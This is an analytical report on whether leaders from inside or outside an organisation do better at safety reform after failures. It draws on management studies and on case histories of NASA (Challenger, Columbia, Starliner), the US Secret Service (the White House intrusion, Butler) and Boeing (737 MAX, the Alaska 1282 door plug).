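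The real results followed a normal curve only loosely. The curve predicts that about 41 of the 133 insiders would change profits by less than two points, but 71 did. It predicts that 44 outsiders would change them by more than six points in either direction, but only 34 did, compared with 28 insiders. Most new leaders of both kinds changed profits little. Quigley and colleagues also capped the most extreme 3 per cent of results at each end so that a few freak cases would not dominate, and a ten-point change lies in or near that range. The example is therefore a reliable guide to the direction of the difference, but not to the exact odds.

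Even so, it helps show when a safety reformer should gamble on an outsider. If safety could be scored on the same scale, an organisation that needed a modest improvement of more than two points would have about a 34 per cent chance of achieving it with an insider and 37 per cent with an outsider, so the choice would barely matter. If it needed more than ten points, an outsider would be over twice as likely to succeed but would still fail about 95 per cent of the time, so the organisation would need to do more than appoint one.

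Appointing an outsider looks better if the board can stop a failing leader in time. Suppose, unrealistically, that a board could spot every leader who was making things worse and undo the harm at once, leaving a score of zero. The average gain would then be about 2.0 points with insiders and 2.5 with outsiders, because the board would avoid the outsiders' larger losses and still get their larger gains. Without this protection, the averages are equal and choosing an outsider only adds risk.

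A company can partly limit the financial damage from a bad chief executive, because accounts appear every few months and directors can dismiss someone who is losing money. Safety problems give much less warning, and nobody can undo a fatal accident. I would not cite the wider spread of results under outsiders as a reason to hire one unless an independent monitor is checking the work itself and the board is willing to act on the findings.

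Profit is also a poor measure of safety, and sometimes rises as safety gets worse. A chief executive who cuts maintenance raises return on assets at once, but the damage may take more than four years to appear, so that leader would be counted as a success in the study. Quigley and colleagues also suggest that outsiders' results vary more partly because outsiders make bigger changes. In a hazardous business, a big reorganisation can itself be dangerous, because people lose track of who was supposed to check what. The two theories about why outsiders' results vary more, which concern what the leader knows and what the board knows, should apply to safety as well, but the study's figures may not.

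*Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, Xiaochi Zhang's 2025 doctoral thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, examines workplace safety, which is closer to the outcome that matters here. Zhang found that chief executives with general, transferable skills improved safety, partly by reducing employees' workloads. The effect was stronger in companies that were short of finance or faced intense competition. Outsiders often have such skills, so the finding mildly supports appointing them. But an insider with a varied early career can also have general skills, and some outsiders are narrow specialists.

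### Reassuring investors and preventing a repeat

Boards also have reason to look outside after a scandal because investors like it. Brian Connelly and colleagues surveyed investors, who disliked the appointment of insiders after dishonesty. Those investors included managers of billion-dollar funds, according to Harbert College of Business, where the researchers worked. The college applied the finding to Volkswagen, which made Matthias Mueller, the head of its Porsche division, chief executive after admitting that it had rigged more than 11 million diesel cars to pass emissions tests. David Ketchen, one of the researchers, said the public would worry that Mueller was a product of the culture behind the cheating. Connelly compared an outside appointment to an expensive engagement ring, which shows that the suitor is serious.

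Real investors reacted in much the same way. *Of Scapegoats and Signals* (Gangloff, Connelly and Shook, 2015) found a positive investor reaction of 3.85 per cent when companies replaced their chief executive with an outsider after financial wrongdoing. The worst reactions came when a company appointed an interim leader or named no successor.

Gangloff, Connelly and Shook worked on both studies, but this finding seems to contradict the survey, in which investors welcomed interim leaders after an integrity failure. The most likely explanation is that survey respondents were judging invented cases. One respondent reasoned that an interim leader gives the board time to search properly. In a real crisis, investors may take the same appointment as a sign that the board has no plan.

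Boards appear to choose successors with this audience in mind. In *Sex, drugs, and . . . financial restatements* (Strategic Organization, 2025), Aaron Hill, Michael Nalick and colleagues compared 59 cases of personal misconduct by chief executives with more than 300 financial scandals between 1997 and 2020. Boards that dismissed a chief executive over personal misconduct were more likely to promote an insider, which implied that the organisation was sound. After financial scandals, boards often recruited outsiders. "It's a signaling move," Hill told the University of Florida. Nalick writes in an article republished by the University of Denver that about half of the chief executives caught up in financial scandals kept their jobs, because they could often shift the blame.

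This adds to the selection effect, because outsiders more often inherit dishonest accounts, while insiders more often follow one badly behaved executive.

The evidence on whether the outsider then prevents a repeat is thin. *Meet the new boss*, a student thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested this on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US firms, between 2000 and 2024. It used Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties, and a proportional hazards model, which estimates how the risk of another violation at any given time varies with a company's circumstances. Neither dismissing the chief executive nor choosing an outsider as the replacement significantly reduced the risk.

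A student thesis deserves less weight than a published study, and a result that is not statistically significant does not prove there was no effect. Counts of violations also have the same weakness as incident counts, because an honest new leader who reports old problems could make the record look worse. Unlike the investor studies, though, the thesis measured what happened after the appointment.

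Investors respond to an appointment before the new leader has done anything. They may be forecasting the company's value reasonably, but that is different from forecasting how many people it will hurt. A recovering share price can give a reformer time and money. It can also take the pressure off directors who would prefer to change nothing else. An outside appointment is therefore better evidence of a board's intentions when it comes with measures that cost money or limit managers' freedom, such as more inspectors or a safety head with real authority to stop work.

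### Career officials and political appointees

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared US federal programmes in bureaus run by career civil servants with those in bureaus run by political appointees. It measured performance by the grades, from 0 to 100, that President George W. Bush's budget office had given 614 programmes, rather than by profit or share price. Budget examiners and the agencies together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme, and half of the score depended on results.

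Programmes under career chiefs averaged 69.6, against 63.5 under Senate-confirmed appointees. Appointees tend to run bigger and more expensive bureaus, which might be harder to manage. Lewis still found a gap of five to six points, roughly the distance between the 90th and 95th percentiles, after allowing for differences such as programme type and budget size. If the Bush administration graded with any bias, it would probably have favoured its own appointees, so the real gap could be larger. However, the difference was not statistically significant when Lewis used the broad grades, such as "adequate" or "effective", with the full set of controls.

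This result does not show that insiders do better, because some political appointees have worked in the bureau before and some career officials have not. A quarter of the Senate-confirmed appointees had worked in the bureau before they ran it, so they may be returners. Of the career chiefs, 29 per cent had never worked there, and a career official who comes from another department is an outsider to the new bureau.

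Lewis's attempt to explain the gap is more useful here because it looked at experience directly. Chiefs who had worked in the bureau before scored about four to five points higher than those who had not. Neither experience in another federal department nor private-sector management experience made a significant difference. This is some of the best statistical support for insiders, since it separates knowledge of one organisation from general managerial skill. However, the result is not very robust, because the estimate became smaller and less precise when Lewis allowed for differences between departments.

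Each extra ten months in the post also went with a score two to two and a half points higher, although the benefit faded and had disappeared by about seven to ten years. On those figures, an outsider who stayed some twenty months longer than an insider would make up most or all of the disadvantage. Career chiefs had served 38 months on average and Senate-confirmed appointees 20, so part of the apparent benefit of a career inside may come from staying longer in the post. Good managers may also stay longer because they are good, but Lewis tested for this kind of problem and found no clear sign of it.

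Appointees also differ from one another. In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, Gallo and Lewis (2010) extended the comparison to 1,016 programmes. Those run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or by career professionals. An average over all appointees mixes specialists whom a president recruits to repair an agency with campaign workers who are owed a job, though the two have little in common.

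The scores need careful interpretation because they applied to individual programmes and rewarded clear goals and orderly management. The Secret Service's Protective Intelligence programme received 95, one of the highest marks in the group graded for the 2006 budget, when the average was 63. The White House intrusion came about a decade later. The mark may have been deserved, since assessing threats is a different job from guarding a building, but it did not measure how well officers guarded the fence.

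## What happened at NASA and the US Secret Service?

NASA and the US Secret Service have each had both insiders and outsiders as leaders after serious failures. Comparing leaders within one agency is fairer in some ways than comparing leaders across hundreds of companies, because the mission and much of the workforce stay the same. Budgets, politics and outside threats still change from one leader to the next, and a handful of leaders is too few to settle the question. But investigators at both agencies examined the safety work itself, which the studies of profit could not do.

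### NASA after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in the cold. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, and it found that the decision to launch had also been flawed. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in such cold, but their managers reversed the advice after NASA officials challenged it. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to this discussion, and the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument.

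Reagan brought back James Fletcher, who had run NASA from 1971 to 1977. Fletcher was closest to a returner, and he had earlier decisions to defend. He had won the Nixon White House's approval for the shuttle, and NASA had chosen the booster manufacturer during his first term. Richard Truly, a two-time shuttle astronaut, took charge of the shuttle programme. He had left NASA in 1983 to run the Navy's space command and returned a few weeks after the accident. The Rogers Commission wanted a new safety office with authority across the agency, and NASA recruited George Rodney from Martin Marietta, an aerospace contractor, to head it. So an outsider from industry ran safety, while people with a history at NASA controlled the money and the schedule.

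NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the booster joint and moved control of the programme from the field centres to headquarters. The White House took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which eased the pressure to fly often. Truly succeeded Fletcher as administrator in 1989. Flights resumed in September 1988, and the next 87 had no fatal accidents.

### Why the reforms did not last

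The next flight, launched in January 2003, was Columbia's last. During launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing another crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, examined NASA's organisation as closely as the foam. It concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident.

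Diane Vaughan, who developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from Challenger, joined the board's staff and wrote most of its chapter comparing the two accidents. The board's conclusions are therefore not independent support for her theory, but the history behind them is specific enough to check. Vaughan (2006), in *Changing NASA*, points out that engineers had written worried memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but there was no similar record of concern about the foam. The shuttle's designers had expected some damage to its heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for replacing them, so when foam damaged tiles on the first flight, in 1981, people classed it as a maintenance problem.

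In 1986, a reformer looking for ignored warnings would have found many about O-rings and very few about foam. To catch the foam problem, someone had to ask why the shuttle kept flying with damage its design specifications did not allow. NASA continued to label the foam harmless even though the first head of its new safety office was an outsider, who would be expected to ask that kind of question.

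The office was also weaker than the Rogers Commission had intended. The Columbia board found that the head of the office never got direct authority over safety across NASA, and that safety staff at the field centres still got their funding from the programmes and centres they were checking. Even if Rodney himself was independent, he did not control most of the people doing the checks.

According to the board, the shuttle programme also lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident, and its workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. For most of those years Daniel Goldin, an outsider from the aerospace company TRW, ran NASA. He had a mandate for change, by which his political superiors meant lower costs. The board's report quotes him scoffing at the idea that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety.

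Vaughan puts much of the responsibility on leaders in the White House and Congress who gave NASA too little money for its ambitions. In her account, this turned the engineering culture of the Apollo moon programme into a "culture of production" that put more weight on deadlines and efficiency. NASA still halted flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it did not make time to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving.

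The board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority. Until then, the managers who needed to launch could also waive the technical requirements that stood in their way. The board wanted a separate group of engineers to take over those requirements, with the power to:

- set technical standards and be the only body that could waive them;
- decide what counted as an anomaly;
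- keep the hazard records and look for trends in them;
- verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch.

Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This would have dealt with much of the foam problem, because programme managers could not have decided by themselves that a debris strike was only a maintenance issue. But the authority's engineers would have seen the same run of safe flights as everyone else, and they too could have come to accept the damage.

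### NASA after Columbia

Sean O'Keefe was already NASA's administrator when Columbia broke up. He was not an engineer, and had come from the White House budget office at the end of 2001 with a brief to control the cost of the International Space Station. His career made him an outsider, but he shared responsibility for the conditions the board criticised. His deadline for completing the core of the station, 19 February 2004, had put shuttle managers under pressure, and NASA had sent some of them a screensaver that counted down to it. O'Keefe accepted the board's recommendations, kept the shuttle grounded and began to set up the technical authority.

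He also hired a consulting firm, Behavioral Science Technology, to survey NASA's culture. The firm reported in 2004 that staff were strongly committed to safety in principle, but that many did not feel comfortable taking concerns to management.

At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, NASA asked an insider, Phillip Meade, to lead the culture change. In PEX Network's *Inside NASA’s approach to revitalizing and transforming organizational culture*, Meade recalls that the request scared him because he had thought the culture was "awesome". His reaction strongly supports the concern that insiders can overlook problems in their own culture. Meade came to believe that people's love of their work was part of the problem, because staff who feared that politicians would cancel a project accepted more risk to save it. Engineers who prided themselves on using data also hesitated to raise a worry they couldn't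 prove. An outsider might have doubted the culture sooner, but would have had to learn why people kept quiet. Meade now works as a consultant on organisational culture, which is a reason to be cautious about his view that the change succeeded.

Michael Griffin, an engineer, replaced O'Keefe in April 2005. He was something of a returner, having worked at NASA in the early 1990s. Three months later, another large piece of foam broke off during the first shuttle flight since the accident. The foam missed the orbiter, but Griffin halted flights for almost a year. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next launch because of foam that remained on the tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that more delay would only create schedule pressure later. The two officials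 did not fight the decision because they thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle. The flight went safely.

This was an improvement on 1986, when the people who approved the launch did not know that anyone had objected. But neither objector had the final power to stop this launch. Griffin's expertise let him judge the technical argument himself, and it probably also made him more willing to overrule the people whose job was to be cautious.

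Griffin also changed the technical authority. At first, headquarters gave selected engineers a warrant over particular systems. Griffin instead ran the authority through each field centre's engineering staff, which moved it further from the separate, centrally funded body the board had described.

### What 22 safe flights prove

The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia, and every crew came home. It is tempting to credit the reforms, but the record would not be surprising even if they had achieved nothing. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk stayed at that level and each flight was independent of the others, the calculation is:

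- chance of losing the shuttle on one flight: 2 ÷ 113, or about 1.8 per cent;
- chance of one safe flight: 111 ÷ 113, or about 98.2 per cent;
- chance of 22 safe flights in a row: (111 ÷ 113)²², or about 67 per cent.

Even if the reforms had been very successful and halved the risk, the chance of 22 safe flights would have risen only to about 82 per cent, about 1.2 times the chance if the reforms had done nothing. With the risk unchanged, it would have taken about 168 flights for the chance of an unbroken safe run to fall below 5 per cent, and the shuttle made only 135 flights in its history.

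The 87 safe flights after Challenger are weaker evidence than they look, because a single accident is a poor guide to the true risk. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and at a risk of one in 25 per flight, the chance of 87 safe flights is only about 3 per cent. But if the risk had been one in 100 all along, the chance would have been about 42 per cent. The new booster joint very probably did make the shuttle safer, but the Columbia board found that the organisation had gone back to its old habits during those 87 flights.

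### Starliner and another outsider

The next major investigation of NASA's culture concerned the first crewed test flight of Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built and NASA agreed to fly. In June 2024 it carried two astronauts to the space station. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could not move forward until the crew and flight controllers got some of them working again. NASA later brought Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned safely on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

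NASA published its investigation on 19 February 2026 under Jared Isaacman, an entrepreneur who had twice flown to orbit privately and had become administrator two months earlier. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organisation had worked. They blamed poor systems engineering at Boeing, but also NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, which had left the agency knowing too little about the capsule. NASA had also accepted more risk because it wanted two companies able to carry crews.

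Thrusters had failed on both earlier flights of Boeing's capsule without crew, and NASA had accepted the risk without determining the cause. One interviewee compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill", and some staff felt that NASA had to prove the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Engineers had described the same reversal before the Challenger accident, and the board that investigated the Columbia accident found it again in 2003. Managers also kept postponing launches by short periods, so in the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch date.

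Isaacman did several things that supporters of outsiders would hope for. He said that the most troubling failures were in leadership and decision-making, and he blamed people up to the level of the former administrator. NASA formally classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. However, the inquiry was finished before Isaacman took office. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that NASA began it in February 2025 under Janet Petro, the head of Kennedy Space Center, who was then acting administrator. The team finished in November, and it was the team that recommended the new classification.

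Isaacman also risked little by criticising other people's decisions. Both of his spaceflights had been on the SpaceX capsule that competes with Starliner, so he was not entirely neutral. Insiders could be candid too. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, had been at the agency for almost 20 years, and he told the same press conference that NASA had failed the two astronauts.

The earlier leadership also deserves some credit, because NASA decided under Isaacman's predecessor, Bill Nelson, not to bring the crew home on Starliner. The arguments over that decision were angry and badly run, but the cautious side won. The investigators wanted clearer decision-making roles and a written plan to rebuild trust, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*. When reporters asked Isaacman in February what "leadership accountability" would mean in practice,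 he gave few specifics, so it is too early to judge him by results.

### The Secret Service panel that wanted an outsider

The Secret Service allows a closer comparison because an outsider led it between career agents, and auditors measured the same things under each director. In December 2014, the panel that reviewed the White House intrusion wrote that the need for change was "too critical right now for the next director to be an insider". It wanted someone with a background in protection, law enforcement or the military.

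At a hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, panel members gave practical reasons for choosing an outside director. Nobody at the agency had worked out what it cost to protect the president properly, so a new director would have to build the budget from nothing and perhaps give up some duties. Staff also doubted that managers applied discipline fairly. Staff had given the panel mixed views about an outsider, though some said it would be a welcome sign of change. By December 2015, many staff were desperate for outside leadership, according to the House Oversight Committee's *United States Secret Service* (2015).

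The panel had argued about insiders in general and had not assessed Joseph Clancy, the acting director, whom President Obama later appointed director. Clancy then made some of the changes that the panel had expected an outsider to make more easily. The GAO found in its 2022 review that the agency had created the post of chief operating officer in 2015 to run its business side, with several senior posts below it for people who were not agents. The agency also began having outside partners assess threats to the White House two to four times a year.

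Old habits persisted under Clancy. In March 2015 two senior agents disturbed the scene of a suspected bomb at the White House. The department's inspector general thought it more likely than not that alcohol had impaired their judgement. The agents should have reported their conduct to their superiors but did not think it serious enough, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

### An insider and an outsider compared

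President Trump appointed Randolph Alles director of the Secret Service in April 2017. Alles, a retired Marine Corps general, had been acting deputy head of US Customs and Border Protection and had never worked for the Secret Service. He had a director's full authority but served only two years before Trump replaced him with James Murray, a career agent, in May 2019.

The panel blamed the 2014 intrusion on a "catastrophic failure of training", and it wanted agents who guard the president and vice president to spend a quarter of their time in training. The GAO published the share they actually spent in each fiscal year (October to September). The table averages these shares over the years that fall mostly under one director and leaves out 2017, when a new director took over.

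| Fiscal years | Director | President's detail, share of regular hours in training | Vice president's detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Julia Pierson, career agent | 3.33% | 1.90% |
| 2015–2016 | Clancy, career agent | 6.59% | 1.45% |
| 2018–2019 | Alles, outsider | 6.65% | 2.55% |
| 2020 | Murray, career agent | 5.70% | 2.70% |

Training for the president's detail roughly doubled under Clancy, from a very low base, and stayed almost the same under Alles. The vice president's detail spent more of its time training under Alles, but still only about one hour in 40. The pandemic affected 2020, so that year is a poor test of Murray. All these figures rely on hours that agents reported themselves and leave out most overtime, so training was a smaller share of the time they actually worked.

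Neither man came close to the target of 25 per cent. In 2021 the agency, with its parent department and the White House budget office, lowered the target to 12 per cent, to be reached by 2025.

Other reforms built up gradually from one director to the next. In February 2019, under Alles, the agency adopted the mission-based budgeting that the panel had wanted, and in August 2021, under Murray, it issued the staffing plan that this budgeting needed. By May 2019, after Clancy and Alles, the agency had carried out 11 of the panel's 19 recommendations, and it completed two more under Murray. The GAO counts the recommendation to appoint an outsider as implemented because Alles held the job, although Clancy came before him and a career agent came after. Counting it as implemented doesn't show that an outsider achieved what the panel thought one would.

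### Butler and the appointment of Sean Curran

On 13 July 2024 a gunman on a roof shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. He wounded Trump and two other people and killed a man in the crowd. The director of the Secret Service, Kimberly Cheatle, had spent most of her career at the agency before a short period in corporate security. She resigned ten days after the shooting, and Ronald Rowe, another career agent, became acting director.

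The Secret Service made basic mistakes: it had not secured the building the gunman used, and communication was poor. Ten days before the shooting, senior officials had received classified intelligence about a threat to Trump's life but had not passed it to the people protecting the rally, according to FedAgent's *Butler One Year Later*. Recognizing that a roof within rifle range needs a guard hardly requires an outsider's fresh perspective, but insider knowledge evidently didn't ensure that one was posted.

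President Biden ordered an independent review, which in October 2024 again called for a director from outside the agency. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the panel's description of the agency as "bureaucratic, complacent, and static". Mark Filip served on both this panel and the one that made the same recommendation ten years earlier, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had shared no members. The second panel also criticised a culture of doing "more with less", and warned that without fundamental reform there would be another failure like the one in Butler, according to WHYY's *Panel looking into Trump assassination attempt says Secret Service needs ‘fundamental reform’*. The panel strongly doubted that investigating financial crime helped the agency protect anyone, KVIA reported. An outsider might find that work easier to give up, but Congress would still have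 to approve removing duties set by law.

In January 2025 Trump appointed Sean Curran, who had joined the Secret Service in 2001 and had led Trump's detail at Butler. Curran was an unusual insider because he had some distance from the old leadership. He had fought headquarters for more protection for Trump, and he was promoted over several higher-ranking officials, according to Hindustan Times' *He rescued Trump from one assassination attempt*. But he had also been a senior agent on the day of the failure, and one former law enforcement official thought he might be too loyal to the agency to overhaul it.

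Curran's closeness to the president could give him real authority to stop events. A White House official recalled Trump joking that he would attend an event only if Curran approved. But a director who owes the job to the president's personal trust may find it harder to refuse the president. In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the Senate to confirm new directors, but the Senate never acted on it.

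In April 2026 a gunman rushed through a checkpoint at a Washington press dinner that Trump was attending. Officers stopped him outside the ballroom. A retired agent argued that the layers of security had worked as intended, while critics asked how the gunman had got so far. Both views are reasonable, and one attack isn't enough to show which is right. The number of attacks also depends on how many people want to carry one out. ABC News' *'Off the charts'* (2026) reported that officials had handled about 10,000 threat-related cases that year by July, and Curran said the threat environment was the most challenging he had seen.

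### What budgets, staffing and short tenures explain

The Secret Service's shortages began before any of these directors took office. At the 2015 hearing, Representative Elijah Cummings read out a 2002 press report that said the agency had taken firearms instructors from its training academy to work on protective details, that departures were causing alarm and that the protective mission was in crisis. A 2007 letter contained similar complaints about budget cuts. Hiring later almost stopped for a time, as basic classes for new agents fell from eight a year to five and then to none. The agency filled the gaps with overtime, which left tired staff with no time to train.

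Neither an insider nor an outsider can fix the Secret Service's staffing shortage without money and several years of recruiting. Between 2014 and July 2020 the agency added 316 uniformed officers and 165 agents to the president's detail, more than the panel had asked for as a first step. But it missed its wider staffing plans in three of the four years from 2017 to 2020. In 2025 Congress provided another $1.2 billion, partly for recruitment and retention, according to Government Executive's *Secret Service commits to continued improvements one year after Trump assassination attempt* (2025). But Curran's deputy, Matthew Quinn, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the agency still had to achieve what it had promised ten years earlier.

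Some decisions were outside the director's control. The panel wanted agents to practise in a replica of the White House, and in 2017 the agency got approval to build one. Four years later, the Department of Homeland Security had still not provided the money.

Directors also left too soon to finish much. Clancy, Alles, Murray, Cheatle and Rowe led the agency between October 2014 and January 2025, for about two years each on average. The panel recommended a new White House fence in December 2014, but construction began only in July 2019, two months after Alles had left, and officials later expected to finish the first phase in March 2023. No director in that period stayed for the whole project. This fits Lewis's finding that federal programmes scored better when their chiefs had been in post longer. But NASA's record suggests that long tenure is not enough, since Goldin stayed for almost ten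 years while the shuttle programme shrank.

Money and time do not fully explain what happened at the Secret Service. GAO's *Secret Service* (2026) found that the agency's budget rose between fiscal years 2015 and 2025, a period with 83 security incidents. The agency changed its protection policies after 25 of them. For the other 58, it did not require anyone to record why no change was needed.

A drone crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, and more drone incidents followed, but the Secret Service had no policy on civilian drones until after the Butler gunman had used one. Clancy, Alles, Murray and Cheatle all served as director during those years, and none of them, including the one outsider, introduced such a policy, though writing one would have cost far less than hiring hundreds of agents. The GAO recommended requiring staff to record their reasons whenever they decide that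 an incident requires no change, and making specific positions responsible for keeping policies up to date.

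## What happened at companies after fatal accidents and safety shutdowns?

The Secret Service can't stop work to fix its problems, but a company sometimes has to, because a regulator can ground its aircraft or keep its reactor shut, and its customers can go elsewhere. Boeing, BP, General Motors, Korean Air and the owner of the Millstone nuclear station all came under this kind of pressure. Between them, they appointed career insiders, a board member, a man who had arrived through a merger, and managers from other firms in the same industry to lead reform. The main questions for each company are what failed, who took over and with what powers, what measurably changed, and what else could explain the change.

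Boeing gets the most space here because three different kinds of leader ran it within five years, and because investigators have published unusually detailed accounts of its safety work.

### Boeing's first round of reform

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Letting one sensor control such a system was a failure of competence, but Boeing had also been dishonest. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, published as *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025), Senator Tammy Duckworth described an internal memo outlining a plan to play down MCAS to regulators. She also said that Boeing had discovered that a cockpit alert did not work on most of the jets but kept building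 them without telling pilots or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation.

The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was an engineer who had spent his whole career at Boeing. Much of Boeing's new safety structure dates from his last year, though he is rarely remembered as a reformer. Between April and August 2019, a board committee reviewed how the company designed aircraft. On its advice, Boeing made all its engineers report up to the chief engineer and set up a product safety organisation. Boeing also opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up.

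Boeing fired its CEO, Dennis Muilenburg, as it became clear that he was making little headway with a crisis that had cost the company $9 billion, according to Reuters' *Boeing fires CEO Muilenburg to restore confidence amid 737 crisis*. Boeing (2019) promised "full transparency" and better communication with regulators under his successor, David Calhoun. That promise was sensible after an integrity failure. Investors tend to want an outsider after such a failure, but Calhoun had been a director while Boeing developed and sold the 737 MAX.

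Under Calhoun, Boeing gave itself the right to take back bonuses from executives who compromised safety. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. It also separated the staff who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf from the design engineers, and in 2022 it gave those staff a neutral adviser with whom they could raise concerns. In 2020 the FAA had already accepted the Boeing airliner business's safety management system, a formal method for finding hazards, judging the risks and checking that the remedies work.

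By the end of 2022, Boeing had, on paper, nearly everything a safety reformer would ask for except an independent monitor. When the Justice Department settled a criminal case over the MAX in January 2021, it required Boeing to pay $2.5 billion but let the company report on its own progress.

### What the expert panel found

Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing in a 2020 law. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024, drawing on more than 250 interviews at six sites, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of company documents. One member, the aerospace engineer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the Ethiopian crash. All the members agreed on the final report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, which contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

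The panel's main finding was a disconnect between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. The panel asked Boeing for evidence that safety came before all other priorities, but what Boeing provided did not match the company's description of itself. Boeing's slogan for its new culture was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw plenty of attention to speaking and little or none to seeking or listening.

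The details explain how a company can add many safety programmes without learning much from them. Employees did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous, so most preferred to tell their manager about problems. The panel could not verify that anyone recorded those conversations or followed them up systematically. A manager who decided people's pay and discipline might also have to investigate a complaint from within the same chain of command. In Leveson's terms, the controller had authority but poor feedback, because an executive who looked only at the official reporting system would have missed much of what the workforce knew.

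More than 1,000 Boeing employees inspect aircraft, approve designs and do other checks on the FAA's behalf. The panel thought the 2021 reorganisation had made it harder for managers to interfere with or punish them. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who goes on furlough.

Boeing also measured its reform by activity. It counted how many people had completed safety training but did not measure whether they had understood it. Boeing changed the manual for its safety management system between 2022 and 2023, and the only explanation it gave employees was "Major Rewrite".

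Executives' pay gave them little direct reason to worry about product safety. The 2022 annual bonus formula paid out 116 per cent of target, of which product safety accounted for 5 percentage points, or about 4 per cent of the award. An executive with a $1 million bonus would have lost roughly $43,000 if the whole safety component had been withheld.

Many employees doubted, with reason, that the safety programme would last. In 2009 Boeing had told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from a formal safety management system. In a 2015 settlement it promised to adopt one, and the FAA accepted Boeing's system in 2020. Staff had by then heard about safety management from three leaders: James McNerney, an outsider from 3M who ran Boeing in 2009; Muilenburg, an insider who was in charge by the end of 2015; and Calhoun, a former director who was in charge by 2020.

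The panel's evidence is limited because it came mainly from interviews and other qualitative methods, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them guarded. The panel also found some good work, including safety training that improved each year and a scheme in which trained employees taught their colleagues. Evidence other than interviews soon supported its account of Boeing's factories.

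### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use as an exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, explained the sequence in the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025):

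1. On 18 September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets. Nobody created the required record.
2. Workers closed it the next day, when none of the technicians who specialised in the job were on duty. They left out the four bolts that hold the plug in place.
3. With no record of the work, nobody knew that the plug needed an inspection.
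4. Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug crept upwards over successive flights until it came off.

This was a simpler failure than MCAS. Preventing it required somebody to notice that workers kept skipping removal records, but it did not require a chief executive who understood aerodynamics. In the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. They also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with the same process. The NTSB judged Boeing's safety management system inadequate for the two years before the accident, when nearly all the reforms of 2019 to 2022 were in place.

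The power to stop work was weak too. FAA inspectors found hundreds of quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024 at Renton and at Spirit AeroSystems' Kansas factory, which made the fuselages. In one case, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026), a Boeing employee pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, though the colleague had already decided that the aircraft did not comply. The FAA's $3.1 million fine for the violations was the most the law allowed, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026), but a small fraction of the price of one jet.

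Weeks after the blowout, Boeing was still asking the FAA for a safety exemption to bring its next MAX model into service sooner. Senate Commerce Committee members heard that it withdrew the request under pressure. In March 2024 Calhoun announced that he would leave.

### Ortberg and the FAA

Kelly Ortberg became Boeing's chief executive on 8 August 2024. He is a mechanical engineer who joined Rockwell Collins, a maker of aircraft electronics, in 1987 and later ran it, according to Boeing (2024). That makes him an outsider to Boeing from within the industry. Rockwell Collins supplied Boeing, so he knew the company as a customer but had not made its decisions.

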